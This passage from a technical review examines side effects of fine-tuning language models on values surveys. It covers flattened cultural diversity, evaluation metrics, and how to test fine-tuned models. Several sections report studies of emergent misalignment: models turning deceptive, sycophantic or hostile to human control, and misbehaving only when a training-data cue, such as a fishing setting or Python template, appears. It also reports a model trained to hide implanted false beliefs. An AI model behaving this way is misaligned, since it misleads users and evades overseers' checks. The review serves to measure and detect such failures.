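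*Aligned but Flattened*, by Jingshen Zhang, Shaoyang Xu and Wenxuan Zhang, measures how well models' answers match people's and how much the models' answers differ between cultures. The researchers fine-tuned six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on WVS answers from 14 countries, including Nigeria, Jordan, China and the United States. Each prompt described a respondent by country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. The researchers tested the models on the same 31 questions used in training, but with different respondents.

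The similarity $S$ of two answers $a$ and $b$ on an ordered scale with $K$ options is $1 - |a-b|/(K-1)$. On questions without an order, it is 1 if the answers are the same and 0 otherwise. If $m_i$ is the model's answer for persona $i$ and $h_i$ is the human answer, the two measures are

$$\text{Alignment} = \mathbb{E}\big[S(m_i, h_i)\big], \qquad \text{Diversity} = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - S(m_i, m_j)\big]$$

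where $i$ and $j$ come from different countries. Both are multiplied by 100 here. Alignment rose in all six models, by between 1.7 points for Gemma 2 and 11.9 for Mistral. The table shows what happened to the variety of their answers.

| Model | Diversity | Different options chosen per question | Answers equal to the most common human one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 → 5.7 | 2.48 → 1.07 | 40.9% → 47.6% |
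| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 → 10.0 | 2.06 → 1.51 | 40.8% → 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 → 3.9 | 2.31 → 1.65 | 41.6% → 56.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.2 → 5.1 | 2.66 → 1.06 | 40.6% → 55.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 → 10.0 | 2.39 → 1.42 | 38.5% → 52.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 → 5.7 | 2.64 → 1.19 | 40.2% → 54.8% |
| Human respondents | 37.9 | 3.61 | 50.0% |

Even with American and Australian respondents left out of the training data, diversity ended below 11 in every model and fell to 0.5 in Gemma.

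Zhang, Xu and Zhang conclude that the models gained alignment by adopting the majority's answers. The last two columns only partly support this, because the models often gave a single answer that was not the most common human one. After training, Gemma gave nearly everyone the same answer to each question, but that answer matched the most common human answer less than half the time.

The clearest case is a question about trust in people of another nationality. Among real respondents, 54% answered "Trust somewhat", 27% "Do not trust very much" and 15% not at all, which leaves about 4% for complete trust. Nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "Do not trust very much" every time. The researchers suggest that this answer is a safe middle position, close to what most people said. But on their similarity score, always giving it would earn about 74 points, while always answering "Trust somewhat"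 would earn about 80. A model that reproduced the human shares exactly but assigned the answers to personas at random would earn only 73. A model can therefore score higher by repeating an answer that 27% of people gave than by matching the whole distribution.

The evidence of harm to particular groups is less consistent. For the worst-matched group of Nigerians, Qwen 2.5's alignment fell from 51.5 to 37.6 and Llama 3.1's from 50.4 to 42.5, but three other models improved and one hardly changed. All six models got worse for this group only when the training data left out both Americans and Australians. This is odd, because removing two rich English-speaking countries should have given Nigerians more weight.

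### What the choice of test and sample contributes

The researchers always took each model's most probable answer instead of drawing answers at random, which can hide differences that a model has learned. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 55% for one persona and 80% for another. Its most probable answer is "yes" for both, so the two personas add nothing to the measured diversity. If the researchers drew answers according to these probabilities, the personas would disagree 47% of the time.

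The human figure of 37.9 comes from comparing individuals, who differ for personal as well as cultural reasons. A model that gives one answer per description can't be expected to reach it. Comparing models before and after training is fairer, since the researchers took the most probable answer both times. But some of the lost variety was probably error. Among the six original models, those with more varied answers matched people less well, with a correlation of −0.91.

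The training data were also limited. They contained 24,324 examples, but each answer appeared with three wordings of the question, which leaves about 8,100 separate answers from 20 people per country. If 55% of a country prefer one of two options, a random sample of 20 people will have a majority for the other option about one time in four. The researchers also chose respondents to get varied answers, not to represent each country. A model trained on such data can learn what the 280 respondents from 14 countries have in common more reliably than how the 20 Nigerians differ from the rest.

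Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, provide the main evidence that flattening is avoidable. They trained low-rank adapters for four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on two American surveys and the WVS. They then divided the chance that two random answers from a model to the same prompt match by the same chance for people. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and a ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as the population. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough training examples, all four came close to 1 on all three surveys.

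Their theory explains why small datasets are risky. If a population splits evenly between two options, two people agree half the time. A model trained on one small sample might split 70 to 30, and a model trained on another might split 30 to 70. The models are unbiased on average, but two answers from either one agree with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. Chance errors in training therefore make answers too uniform. Systematic errors can make answers more or less uniform, so a small dataset can also make them too varied.

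The problem has to shrink as the model learns the population's distribution. If $C(p)$ is the chance that two people agree and $C(q)$ the chance that two of the model's answers do, then

$$\big|C(p) - C(q)\big| \le \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's distribution is from the human one. A divergence of 0.01 allows a gap of at most 0.1. This rules out the idea that supervised fine-tuning must flatten answers, provided that the researcher draws them at random. But a median ratio near 1 can coexist with severe flattening for a few groups.

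### The low-rank explanation

Zhang, Xu and Zhang propose a deeper cause. Neural networks tend to find solutions that use few independent directions, and they suspect that fine-tuning squeezes many cultures into too few of them. They listed the 100 most active neurons in each layer for every question, then combined the lists across questions. In most cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons on the original model's list were also on the fine-tuned model's list. In most models, the newly listed neurons numbered less than half of the original total.

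This shows that the models process survey questions differently after training, but we can infer little about rank from it. Counting active neurons doesn't measure how many directions they represent, because a thousand neurons that always rise and fall together represent one direction, while ten that vary independently represent ten. Fine-tuning on something unrelated to culture, such as arithmetic questions in the same format, might also have changed the list just as much, but there was no comparison with a model trained that way.

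The researchers say that the analysis is not a rigorous causal test. The results of Skobelev and colleagues are evidence against a strict version of the idea, because their adapters were low-rank by design and still brought the variety of answers close to the human level.

### Post-training and survey fine-tuning compared

Ziaei measured the spread of the model's answers at successive stages of training, which separates the effect of post-training from that of survey fine-tuning. Each persona described a respondent's age, sex, country, religion, trust in others and position on the Inglehart-Welzel map in about 60 words. The survey fine-tuning used 100,000 answers to 15 questions, and the test used six other questions. The table gives accuracy and the ratio of the standard deviation of the model's answers to that of people's answers. The Western countries are Australia, Britain, Germany, the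 Netherlands and the United States.

| Stage | Accuracy | Spread, Western countries | Spread, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B base model | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After survey fine-tuning | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

General post-training had already removed about half of the spread of answers before survey fine-tuning began, and had created a gap between Western and other countries. Survey fine-tuning raised accuracy by 8.2 points and brought the answers closer to the human distributions, but reduced the spread further. The gap between Western and other countries depends on the model, since it never exceeded 0.08 in Qwen 3.5 9B.

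Always taking the most probable answer does not explain these losses. When Ziaei instead sampled answers from the survey-tuned model, its overall spread rose only from 0.50 to 0.51. Ziaei had trained the model with DPO, on pairs in which the preferred answer was the respondent's own and the rejected one was someone else's. DPO has a different optimum from supervised fine-tuning, so this result does not necessarily contradict Skobelev and colleagues.

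Suppose that a question has two answers and that 60% of the people who fit a persona choose the first. The first answer then wins 60% of the pairs. The DPO loss is lowest when the implied probability of winning is also 0.6, which requires

$$\frac{\rho_1}{\rho_2} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta} = 1.5^{20} \approx 3{,}300$$

with Ziaei's setting of $\beta = 0.05$. Here $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the factors by which training changes the probabilities of the two answers. If the original model considered them equally likely, the ideal DPO model would give the first answer 99.97% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on the same people has its lowest loss at 60%. A single pass through the data may stop well short of either optimum, but the direction fits the results. In Qwen, spread fell from 0.73 to 0.62 with DPO and only to 0.68 with supervised fine-tuning.

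Reinforcement learning can reduce the variety of answers even faster. Ziaei rewarded Qwen for each answer according to how popular that answer was in the respondent's country. A model earns the most reward by always giving the most popular answer, and the spread of Qwen's answers fell to 0.21.

Some narrowing is unavoidable when a model makes a single guess per person, because a persona leaves out much of what shapes someone's views. If $X$ is the persona and $Y$ the answer, the average answer for each persona varies less than the answers themselves:

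$$\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]\big) \le \text{Var}(Y)$$

If two equally common personas average 4 and 6, with a standard deviation of 2 within each, the total variance is 5. Guessing each persona's average gives a variance of only 1, so the standard deviation of the guesses is $\sqrt{1/5}$, or 45%, of the human one. The narrowing comes from reducing the model's probabilities to one guess. Ziaei suggests that the loss function used in fine-tuning leads models to these averages, but that is not quite right, because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the shares of people who give each answer.

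*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) supports the view that the task itself contributes to the loss of variety. When predicting survey answers, a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees, had a variance ratio of 0.72, which is within the language models' range of 0.67 to 0.85.

For Ziaei's personas, the best possible single guesses would have an average spread of about 0.31. The survey-tuned model's spread for Americans was 0.73, well above the 0.41 expected from the best guesses, so it probably added differences that the personas did not justify. Its spread for Nigerians was 0.11, far below the expected 0.31, and its spread for Ethiopians was also far below the expected level. Missing information about individuals cannot explain this loss of variety, because the model failed to use the information it had.

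Post-training can make a model give the same answer regardless of which respondent it simulates. When asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, the survey-tuned Llama model answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents. On the ten-point scale, where 1 means never, the real average was 3.4 in Kenya and 2.2 in Nigeria. GPT-4o, which had no survey fine-tuning, also gave the same answer every time. This is desirable in a chatbot, but in a simulated survey it would hide a serious social problem.

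Answers that disappear from a model's output may still exist inside it. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) compared 26 models with survey answers from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. When a model refused to answer, the probabilities it computed for the options often matched the human answers better than its freely written replies did. The researchers conclude that safety training mostly suppresses cultural knowledge rather than erasing it. Their study covers general post-training, and nobody has shown that the same holds for answers lost in survey fine-tuning.

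### Scores on factual tests

Adilazuarda and colleagues also gave their ten single-culture adapters a multiple-choice exam on subjects such as mathematics, biology and chemistry. Training on survey answers should not affect scores in these subjects. The average F1 score, out of 100, fell from 45.4 to 42.8 for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and from 35.1 to 33.6 for its base version. The paper's text describes the instruction-tuned model as improving, but its figures show this fall.

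The averages hide implausibly large differences between adapters. In the base model, the Turkish adapter scored 19.7, while the Bengali one scored 48.7, well above the original model, even though survey answers from Bangladesh cannot have taught it subjects like chemistry. The American adapters provide a rough check on the noise. The researchers trained an adapter for each culture once on English data and once on data in the culture's own language, which should be nearly the same for Americans. In the instruction-tuned model, the two American adapters scored 42.8 and 49.2. This difference of more than six points makes an average fall of 2.6 hard to interpret.

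The researchers then added material from two other sources to the survey answers: Wikipedia articles about each culture, and NormAd, a collection of social norms with short stories that illustrate them. The table shows the exam scores for the three instruction-tuned models.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 42.8 | 45.3 | 68.3 |
| Survey answers and Wikipedia | 49.0 | 47.1 | 68.2 |
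| Survey answers and norms | 50.4 | 55.2 | 67.5 |
| All three | 52.6 | 64.9 | 67.3 |
| Norms only | 19.6 | 8.1 | 65.6 |

Most of the apparent loss of knowledge in the last row for Llama and Gemma is due to the format of their replies. After training on norms alone, 72% of Llama's exam replies and 83% of Gemma's were unusable. The scoring program searched for a letter after the label "Answer" and recorded an "A" if it found none. The survey examples contained that label, but the norm examples did not. Every exam reply was usable when the training data included survey answers.

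Format cannot explain the gains in the other rows, because all of those replies were usable. The added material probably didn't teach the models scientific facts either, since it consisted of 76 to 434 sentences from Wikipedia and 27 to 239 norm examples per culture. It may instead have kept the models from adapting too closely to short survey answers. Qwen, which had the highest scores throughout, did not improve.

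Training that added knowledge did not always make the cultures more distinct. On the researchers' distinctiveness score, adding norms to survey answers raised Llama from 0.76 to 0.89 and Gemma and Qwen by 0.02 each. Using all three sources, the best combination for the exam, brought Llama back to 0.76 and lowered Gemma and Qwen below their scores with survey answers alone.

A lower score after fine-tuning does not always mean that a model has lost knowledge. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites earlier studies that reached different conclusions. One attributed most of the decline to a weaker ability to follow instructions, another found that fine-tuning distorts how a model infers which task it has been given, and a third reported real losses of knowledge and reasoning that grew with model size. Cultural training does not always cause these problems.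 *CultureVLM* (2025) reports little change on general tests after teaching image-and-text models about the cultures of more than 100 countries. Its training data included extensive explanations, unlike survey answers that consist of a single number.

### Widely shared norms

Ramezani and Xu found an early version of this trade-off in GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. They trained it on sentences stating that a person in a given country believes that, for example, divorce is never justifiable. The correlation between its moral scores and national averages rose from 0.27 to 0.83 for country-topic pairs outside the training data. The correlation rose to 0.76 for new countries and 0.51 for new topics.

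At the same time, the model got worse at judging widely shared norms, such as the rule against killing. The correlation between its judgments and the ratings of 234 English speakers fell from 0.80 to about 0.71. Training on a Pew Research Center survey instead lowered it to between 0.61 and 0.67. The model may have lost some of its knowledge of these norms. A simpler possible explanation is that the test questions were unlike anything in the fine-tuning data, because every training sentence named a country and the questions about shared norms named none.

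In this experiment, the model still distinguished between countries after fine-tuning, and it became better at identifying the topics on which they disagree. The correlation between its variation across countries and the real variation rose from 0.58 to 0.89. Ramezani and Xu calculated their scores from the probabilities of opposing statements, so even small differences between countries could affect the result. But a correlation does not measure how large those differences are, and it would have been the same if fine-tuning had shrunk them all to a tenth of their size.

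## Testing a fine-tuned model for side effects

A single reasonable test would have missed many of the side effects described so far. An average over non-target groups hid the harm to Bielik's Chinese personas, and overall BBQ accuracy hid the extra guessing on ambiguous questions. A thorough check therefore needs several measurements, some of which the tester must plan before training.

### The tests in order

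Testing starts with asking the original model every question that will be put to the fine-tuned model. Without this baseline, testers can mistake a fault the model already had for an effect of fine-tuning. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that eight models gave deceptive answers to 40 to 70% of its deception questions before any fine-tuning, so a rate of 60% afterwards would by itself be weak evidence of a side effect. Running the original model twice also shows how much its answers vary by chance.

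The tester then holds out some questions from the trained topics to check for memorising, and some entire topics to see how far the change spreads. Ziaei sorted 21 survey questions into four topics but held out no economic questions, so the results can't show how training affected economic answers. The persona prompts can also reveal the answers to test questions. One of Ziaei's test questions was whether men make better political leaders than women, and the prompts included an index of the respondent's values that was partly based on that answer.

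After training, evaluators ask the model the same unseen questions for the target group and for as many other groups as the human data allow. The most informative groups are those whose real answers lie on opposite sides of the model's original answer, because a general shift will bring the model closer to one group and take it further from the other. Results need to be reported separately for each group and type of question, since the model's answers on religion can shift in a different direction from its answers on politics.

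The next tests cover other social biases, general conduct and knowledge, which a values survey doesn't measure. Open-ended tasks come last because they take the most work to score, but they are necessary because Joshi and colleagues found most of the damage in tasks where the model had to write something. After cultural fine-tuning, suitable tasks include giving advice on a family dispute or writing a reference for a job applicant, each repeated for people from several countries.

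### A control that isolates the content

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour whatever the data contains. To find out which changes come from the content, the tester fine-tunes a second copy of the base model on harmless data of the same size and format, with the same settings. If a change appears in both fine-tuned models, the format or the training process probably caused it. If it appears only in the original fine-tuned model, the content more likely caused it.

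As a control in their experiments on false facts, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues paired each dataset asserting a false outcome with a matching one asserting the true outcome. Models trained on the true versions gave concerning answers about as often as the original model, while models trained on the false versions gave them more often. The subject and style of the questions therefore can't explain the difference.

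Fine-tuning on unusual data may have side effects even when the data is harmless. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,000 harmless conversations that expressed unpopular tastes in art, music and colours. Of its coherent answers to the eight standard misalignment questions, 5.88% were misaligned. The rate was 4.52% for another copy trained on 200 correct answers that mentioned manure or stool samples. Other researchers had reported 4.01% after training on insecure code. An unusual dataset therefore needs two controls, one with ordinary answers and one with answers that are harmless but equally strange.

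A control for a model fine-tuned on survey answers could keep the persona prompts but replace the human answers with the original model's most common ones. If the Chinese personas' answers still changed, American opinions could not be the cause. Jinnai came close to such a control by training a model on ordinary chatbot requests in Japanese. This training raised the model's score on a test of Japanese moral judgements.

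### Eight behaviours instead of one rate

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* introduces EMERGE, a benchmark for emergent misalignment that includes most of these precautions. Its 3,202 test items cover eight behaviours: abusive content, hostility to human control, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination (stating invented facts) and sycophancy. The researchers trained low-rank adapters for eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets, producing 104 fine-tuned models. For each one, they left out test items on the subject of its training data and dropped any behaviour with fewer than 100 items remaining.

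If $r$ is the share of bad answers before fine-tuning and $r'$ the share afterwards, the benchmark reports

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means every answer is now bad. A rise in bad answers from 10% to 55% scores 0.5, as does a rise from 70% to 85%. This scaling makes behaviours with different starting points comparable, but it can also make a modest change look large. Gemma-4-31B's deception rate rose by 12.3 percentage points, which gave a score of 0.425 because only about 30% of its answers could still get worse.

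The table shows averages over the 13 datasets. The last three columns are changes in percentage points.

| Model | All behaviours | Deception | Discrimination | Ability | Coherent answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.698 | −6.7 | −23.0 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.333 | −1.7 | −11.1 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.245 | +1.0 | −26.5 | −2.8 |
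| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.207 | +1.3 | −14.2 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.224 | −5.9 | −16.7 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.170 | +0.6 | −12.9 | −1.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.014 | +0.3 | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | −0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

The matched controls averaged −0.023, compared with 0.233 for the models trained on bad data, so the content of the answers caused nearly all of the shift. Twelve of the 13 controls used the same prompts as the bad dataset, with good answers. The control for insecure code used different programming requests. Ministral scored 0.275 after training on that control, far above any other control, so training on code in general may have caused part of its shift after training on insecure code.

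Most earlier studies reported only the share of misaligned answers to a few open questions. Across the 104 models, this rate on the eight standard questions tracked the overall size of the change well (its rank correlation with the average EMERGE score was 0.84), but it was a poor predictor of which behaviours changed. Among pairs of models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Models trained on insecure code averaged 0.00 on the standard questions but 0.18 on discrimination, the score that matters most to someone trying to correct a bias.

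Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so small differences in the table may not appear in a repeat run. Qwen3.8's immunity to side effects is also doubtful, because its design let the adapters change the attention matrices in only 16 of its 64 layers. The same data might affect it more with another fine-tuning method.

### How much depends on the judge

Another language model usually scores open-ended answers, and the choice of that model can affect the result as much as the fine-tuning does. *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge*, a blog post from June 2026, describes one set of about 400 answers from a model trained on risky financial advice. GPT-4o rated 9.85% of them as misaligned, the open-weight GPT-OSS 5.75%, and a small Llama model 0.50%.

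The measured rate of misalignment also depends on the cut-off, which is usually an alignment score of 30 out of 100. Judges tend to give round numbers and often give exactly 30, so it matters whether that score counts as misaligned. For one model trained on bad legal advice, Gupta and colleagues found a rate of 42.00% if it did and 26.87% if it didn't. They recommend averaging all the scores the judge might give, weighted by their probabilities. A judge that puts 60% on a score of 30 and 40% on a score of 40 then gives 34. With this method, the rate was 32.71% under either rule.

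Comparisons between models depend less on the choice of scoring cut-off than misalignment rates do. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that misalignment fell by an average of 1.6 points with a cut-off of 20 and 6.7 points with a cut-off of 40, but it fell in at least 96% of the training runs at every cut-off tested. EMERGE's ranking of models also barely changed across 15 combinations of cut-offs for alignment and coherence. The same judge should therefore score the original model, the fine-tuned model and the control, and a rate from one study should not be used as the baseline for another.

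A judge also needs checking against people who don't know which model wrote each answer. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of answers on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If a person finds 90% of answers harmless, a judge that calls everything harmless agrees with that person 90% of the time, but its kappa is 0. EMERGE's two judges had an average kappa of about 0.60 with a human rater and 0.80 with each other. The human-labelled sample contained extra hard cases, which probably explains some of the gap, but two judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes.

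Even a good judge is unreliable when misbehaviour is rare. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), the judge's agreement with human labels on 320 answers had a kappa of 0.871. It caught 85.1% of the misaligned answers and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the others. A perfectly behaved model would therefore appear to misbehave 1.1% of the time. If the true rate were 1%, more than half of the flagged answers would be false alarms.

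### Lost ability that looks like a change of values

A fine-tuned model may give dangerous advice because it has become malicious or because it has lost the ability to answer correctly. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, fine-tuned the small Qwen3-4B on ordinary datasets. One version, trained on customer-support conversations, told a user that it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet. The judge marked the answer as misaligned, but Hao and Andrews attribute the error to a lack of knowledge about how outlets work.

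Hao and Andrews also found answers that merely carried over habits from the training data. A model trained on fiction answered a serious question about scuba diving with a rambling story, and others replied to ordinary questions in database code. When Hao and Andrews described the training data to the judge and told it to discount such habits, the misalignment rates fell, leaving only traces for finance and fiction. A researcher behind the original insecure-code experiments replied that these errors matter less for detecting emergent misalignment than for comparing its strength between models. However, a judge given a description of the training data no longer scores blind, and the description may bias its scores.

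Separate tests of ability help show whether a high misalignment score reflects lost ability. EMERGE tests science knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, and treats a fall of more than five points alongside rising misalignment as a warning. Ministral's ability fell by more than this, so some of its high score may reflect lost ability. Across the models, though, loss of ability explained little, since its correlation with the four behaviours that have a reference answer, such as hallucination and sycophancy, was never stronger than −0.27.

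Unusable answers and refusals can also distort the result. EMERGE scores only coherent answers, and the share of these from Qwen3-8B fell by 26.5 points after fine-tuning, so its score covers a smaller and perhaps unrepresentative set. EMERGE counts a refusal as good behaviour when the request is dangerous, but excludes refusals when the question has a right answer. In a values survey, a model that starts refusing questions about abortion for one country can seem to match that country better because the hardest question is no longer scored. Each group's score should therefore be reported with the number of missing answers.

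### Misbehaviour only on prompts that resemble the training data

A fine-tuned model can behave normally on every general test and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. For example, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 80% were ordinary and 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and it matched the original model's accuracy on a truthfulness test. But when the user was bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. When the question about making money quickly mentioned the maritime industry, 4.3% of its answers were misaligned.

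The cue that triggers a side effect can be a format rather than a subject. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked it the standard questions twice, once normally and once with an instruction to fill in a template written as a Python string.

| Model and share of insecure code | Normal prompt | Python template |
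|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The average rate of misaligned answers rose with the share of insecure code in the training data, but some questions did not follow this pattern. When GPT-4o was asked what it would do with one wish, its answers were most often misaligned at an intermediate share. A test with only a few questions could therefore rank two datasets in the wrong order.

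EMERGE deliberately leaves out questions on the training subject so that it doesn't count bad medical advice as a side effect of training on bad medical advice. But these results suggest that a model could pass if it misbehaves only when it sees a cue from its training data. To catch this, a test should still avoid the training subject but ask each question in two versions, an ordinary one and one that borrows the training data's format, wording or setting. The original model should answer both versions too, in case the cue changes its answers even without fine-tuning.

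For a model like Bielik, the obvious cues that might trigger a side effect are the persona description, the survey wording and the request for a single number. A tester could ask about religion in an ordinary conversation and again in survey form. The tester could also ask factual questions in survey form, such as how dangerous it is, on a scale from 1 to 10, to mix two cleaning products. If fine-tuning raised those ratings too, the model would have learned to give higher numbers rather than a view about God.

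### Telling real changes from chance

Because both versions of a model answer the same questions, only the answers that changed carry information about the difference. Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions before and after fine-tuning, and that 60 answers change from wrong to right and 100 from right to wrong. If fine-tuning had no overall effect, each changed answer would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

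$$\chi^2 = \frac{(100 - 60)^2}{100 + 60} = \frac{1600}{160} = 10$$

A value this large or larger would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time (p ≈ 0.002). If accuracy had fallen from 80% to 76%, a test that treated the two sets of answers as unrelated would give p ≈ 0.03, much weaker evidence from the same data. McNemar's test assumes that the questions are independent, so ten rewordings of one question should not count as ten questions. The result also applies only to the fine-tuned model tested, so showing that the dataset regularly has this effect takes several training runs with different random starting points.

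Opposite effects can cancel in the same calculation. Here is an invented example with two groups:

| | Improved | Worsened | $\chi^2$ | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 45 | 15 | 15 | 0.0001 |
| Group B | 15 | 45 | 15 | 0.0001 |
| Both together | 60 | 60 | 0 | 1 |

Splitting the results by group fixes this problem but makes false positives likely. With 63 personas and the usual 5% threshold, about three will show a significant change even if fine-tuning had no effect. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be $1 - 0.95^{63}$, or 96%.

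The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. That gives 0.05/63, or 0.0008, and even the result of 60 against 100 would no longer count as significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less severe. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one for which

$$p_{(k)} \le 0.05 \times \frac{k}{63}$$

and treats that result and all smaller ones as real. On average, about 5% of the flagged groups or fewer will then be false alarms, provided that the tests are independent or related in the usual positive way. This suits a first search for harmed groups, which the tester can follow up with fresh questions. A few comparisons chosen in advance, such as one for each country, lose less power to the correction.

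A non-significant result does not show that a group is safe, especially if the group is small. It is better to decide beforehand how much harm is acceptable, then check whether the confidence interval stays below that limit. For instance, zero misaligned answers out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

### Traces in the model's activations

All of these tests require guessing which questions to ask. A different approach compares the two models' internal activations, or their raw output scores, on text unrelated to the training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave 10,000 ordinary web texts to the original and the fine-tuned model. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference in activations at a middle layer:

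$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\Big(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x)\Big)$$

They then identified the words that this difference made most likely. They also added an amplified version of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the likely words included "stocks" and "investments", and with the amplified difference added, the model responded to a request for a joke with text about tripling one's risk. The method also revealed a preference for cats in a model trained only on lists of numbers.

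Minder and colleagues had GPT-5 work out what each of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models had learned. With the activation results and five test prompts, it identified at least the broad subject or nature of the training for 91% of the models. Without those results, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. The researchers regard the trace in the activations as a form of overfitting, because a model whose training examples all concern one subject can lower its loss by always favouring that subject. Removing the trace made predictions worse on the training data but better on ordinary web text in two of three models.

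Finding no trace of fine-tuning in a model is weak evidence that it is safe. When the researchers mixed ordinary text into the training data, most of the trace disappeared. With equal amounts of each, GPT-5 could on average identify at most the broad subject of the fine-tuning. Mixing in ordinary data also hid the misbehaviour in the recipe experiment, so both kinds of test can fail on the same model. General chat training also left little or no readable trace.

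Later methods work better on mixed data. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that the two models give every possible next token, and counts which tokens' scores fine-tuning raised most often. The method needs no access to activations, and it beat the earlier method at every mixing ratio tested. On a Llama model trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to hide them, it found words related to at least a third of the beliefs. When run on Spanish and multilingual texts, it found colour words related to a belief about Spanish replies. After a cultural fine-tune, it therefore makes sense to also run the comparison on text in the languages of non-target groups.

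*Activation Oracles* (2025) uses a language model trained to describe activations. On models whose training data was half ordinary chat, it reports results similar to those of Minder and colleagues' method. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) recovers exact names and numbers from the training documents by contrasting the two models' outputs. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) translates the activation difference using its estimated effect on the model's final layer. Most of this work aims to discover what a model was trained on, which a developer already knows.

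*Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) is closer to what a developer needs because its method aims to predict side effects by comparing models on general text. The paper reports up to 95% accuracy for models that had dangerous knowledge removed, developed emergent misalignment or underwent harmless fine-tuning. None of those cases involved survey answers, so for a cultural fine-tune the method can suggest where to look for side effects but cannot replace a comparison with human data.

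### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Possible causes | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| The target group improves only on trained questions | Memorising, or learning limited to one topic | New questions on trained topics, then on unseen topics |
| All groups' answers move the same way | A shift in values, or a habit of giving high numbers | The same questions with reversed scales |
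| The average for non-target groups stays the same | No effect, or gains and losses that cancel | Changes for each group, corrected for the number of groups |
| Accuracy falls on ambiguous bias questions | More stereotyping, or more guessing in general | Which group the wrong guesses favour |
| The model gives more harmful advice | Changed conduct, or lost knowledge | Ability tests and a matched control |
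| The matched control changes just as much | Data format, or the training process itself | A further control in a different format |
| Two studies report different misalignment rates | Different models, or different judges and cut-offs | One judge rescoring both sets of answers at several cut-offs |
| General tests look normal but users report problems | Chance, or misbehaviour tied to a cue | The same questions with and without features of the training data |

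## Reducing the side effects

A developer can try to prevent side effects by changing the data, the loss, the training procedure or the way the finished model uses its adapters. Most of the evidence on training procedures comes from work on emergent misalignment, so their value for cultural fine-tuning is partly inferred.

### Training on several cultures together

The most direct way to reduce side effects on non-target groups is to include their answers in the training data. An adapter that shifts every persona's answers in the same direction will fit some of that data badly wherever the groups disagree, so training favours an adapter that distinguishes between the groups.

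Xu, Leng and colleagues tested joint training with CultureSPA, a method that needs no human answers. They started from 260 questions in the World Values Survey and had a language model write about 13,000 more. Llama 3 8B answered each new question once without a country in the prompt, then once as a person from each of 18 countries. If naming the country changed the answer, they added the question and the new answer to the training data, for a total of 62,127 examples.

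The researchers trained one model on all the countries and 18 models on one country each. They scored the models out of 100 for closeness to each country's most common survey answers. A model given a country prompt but no fine-tuning scored 66.22.

| Share of the training data | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
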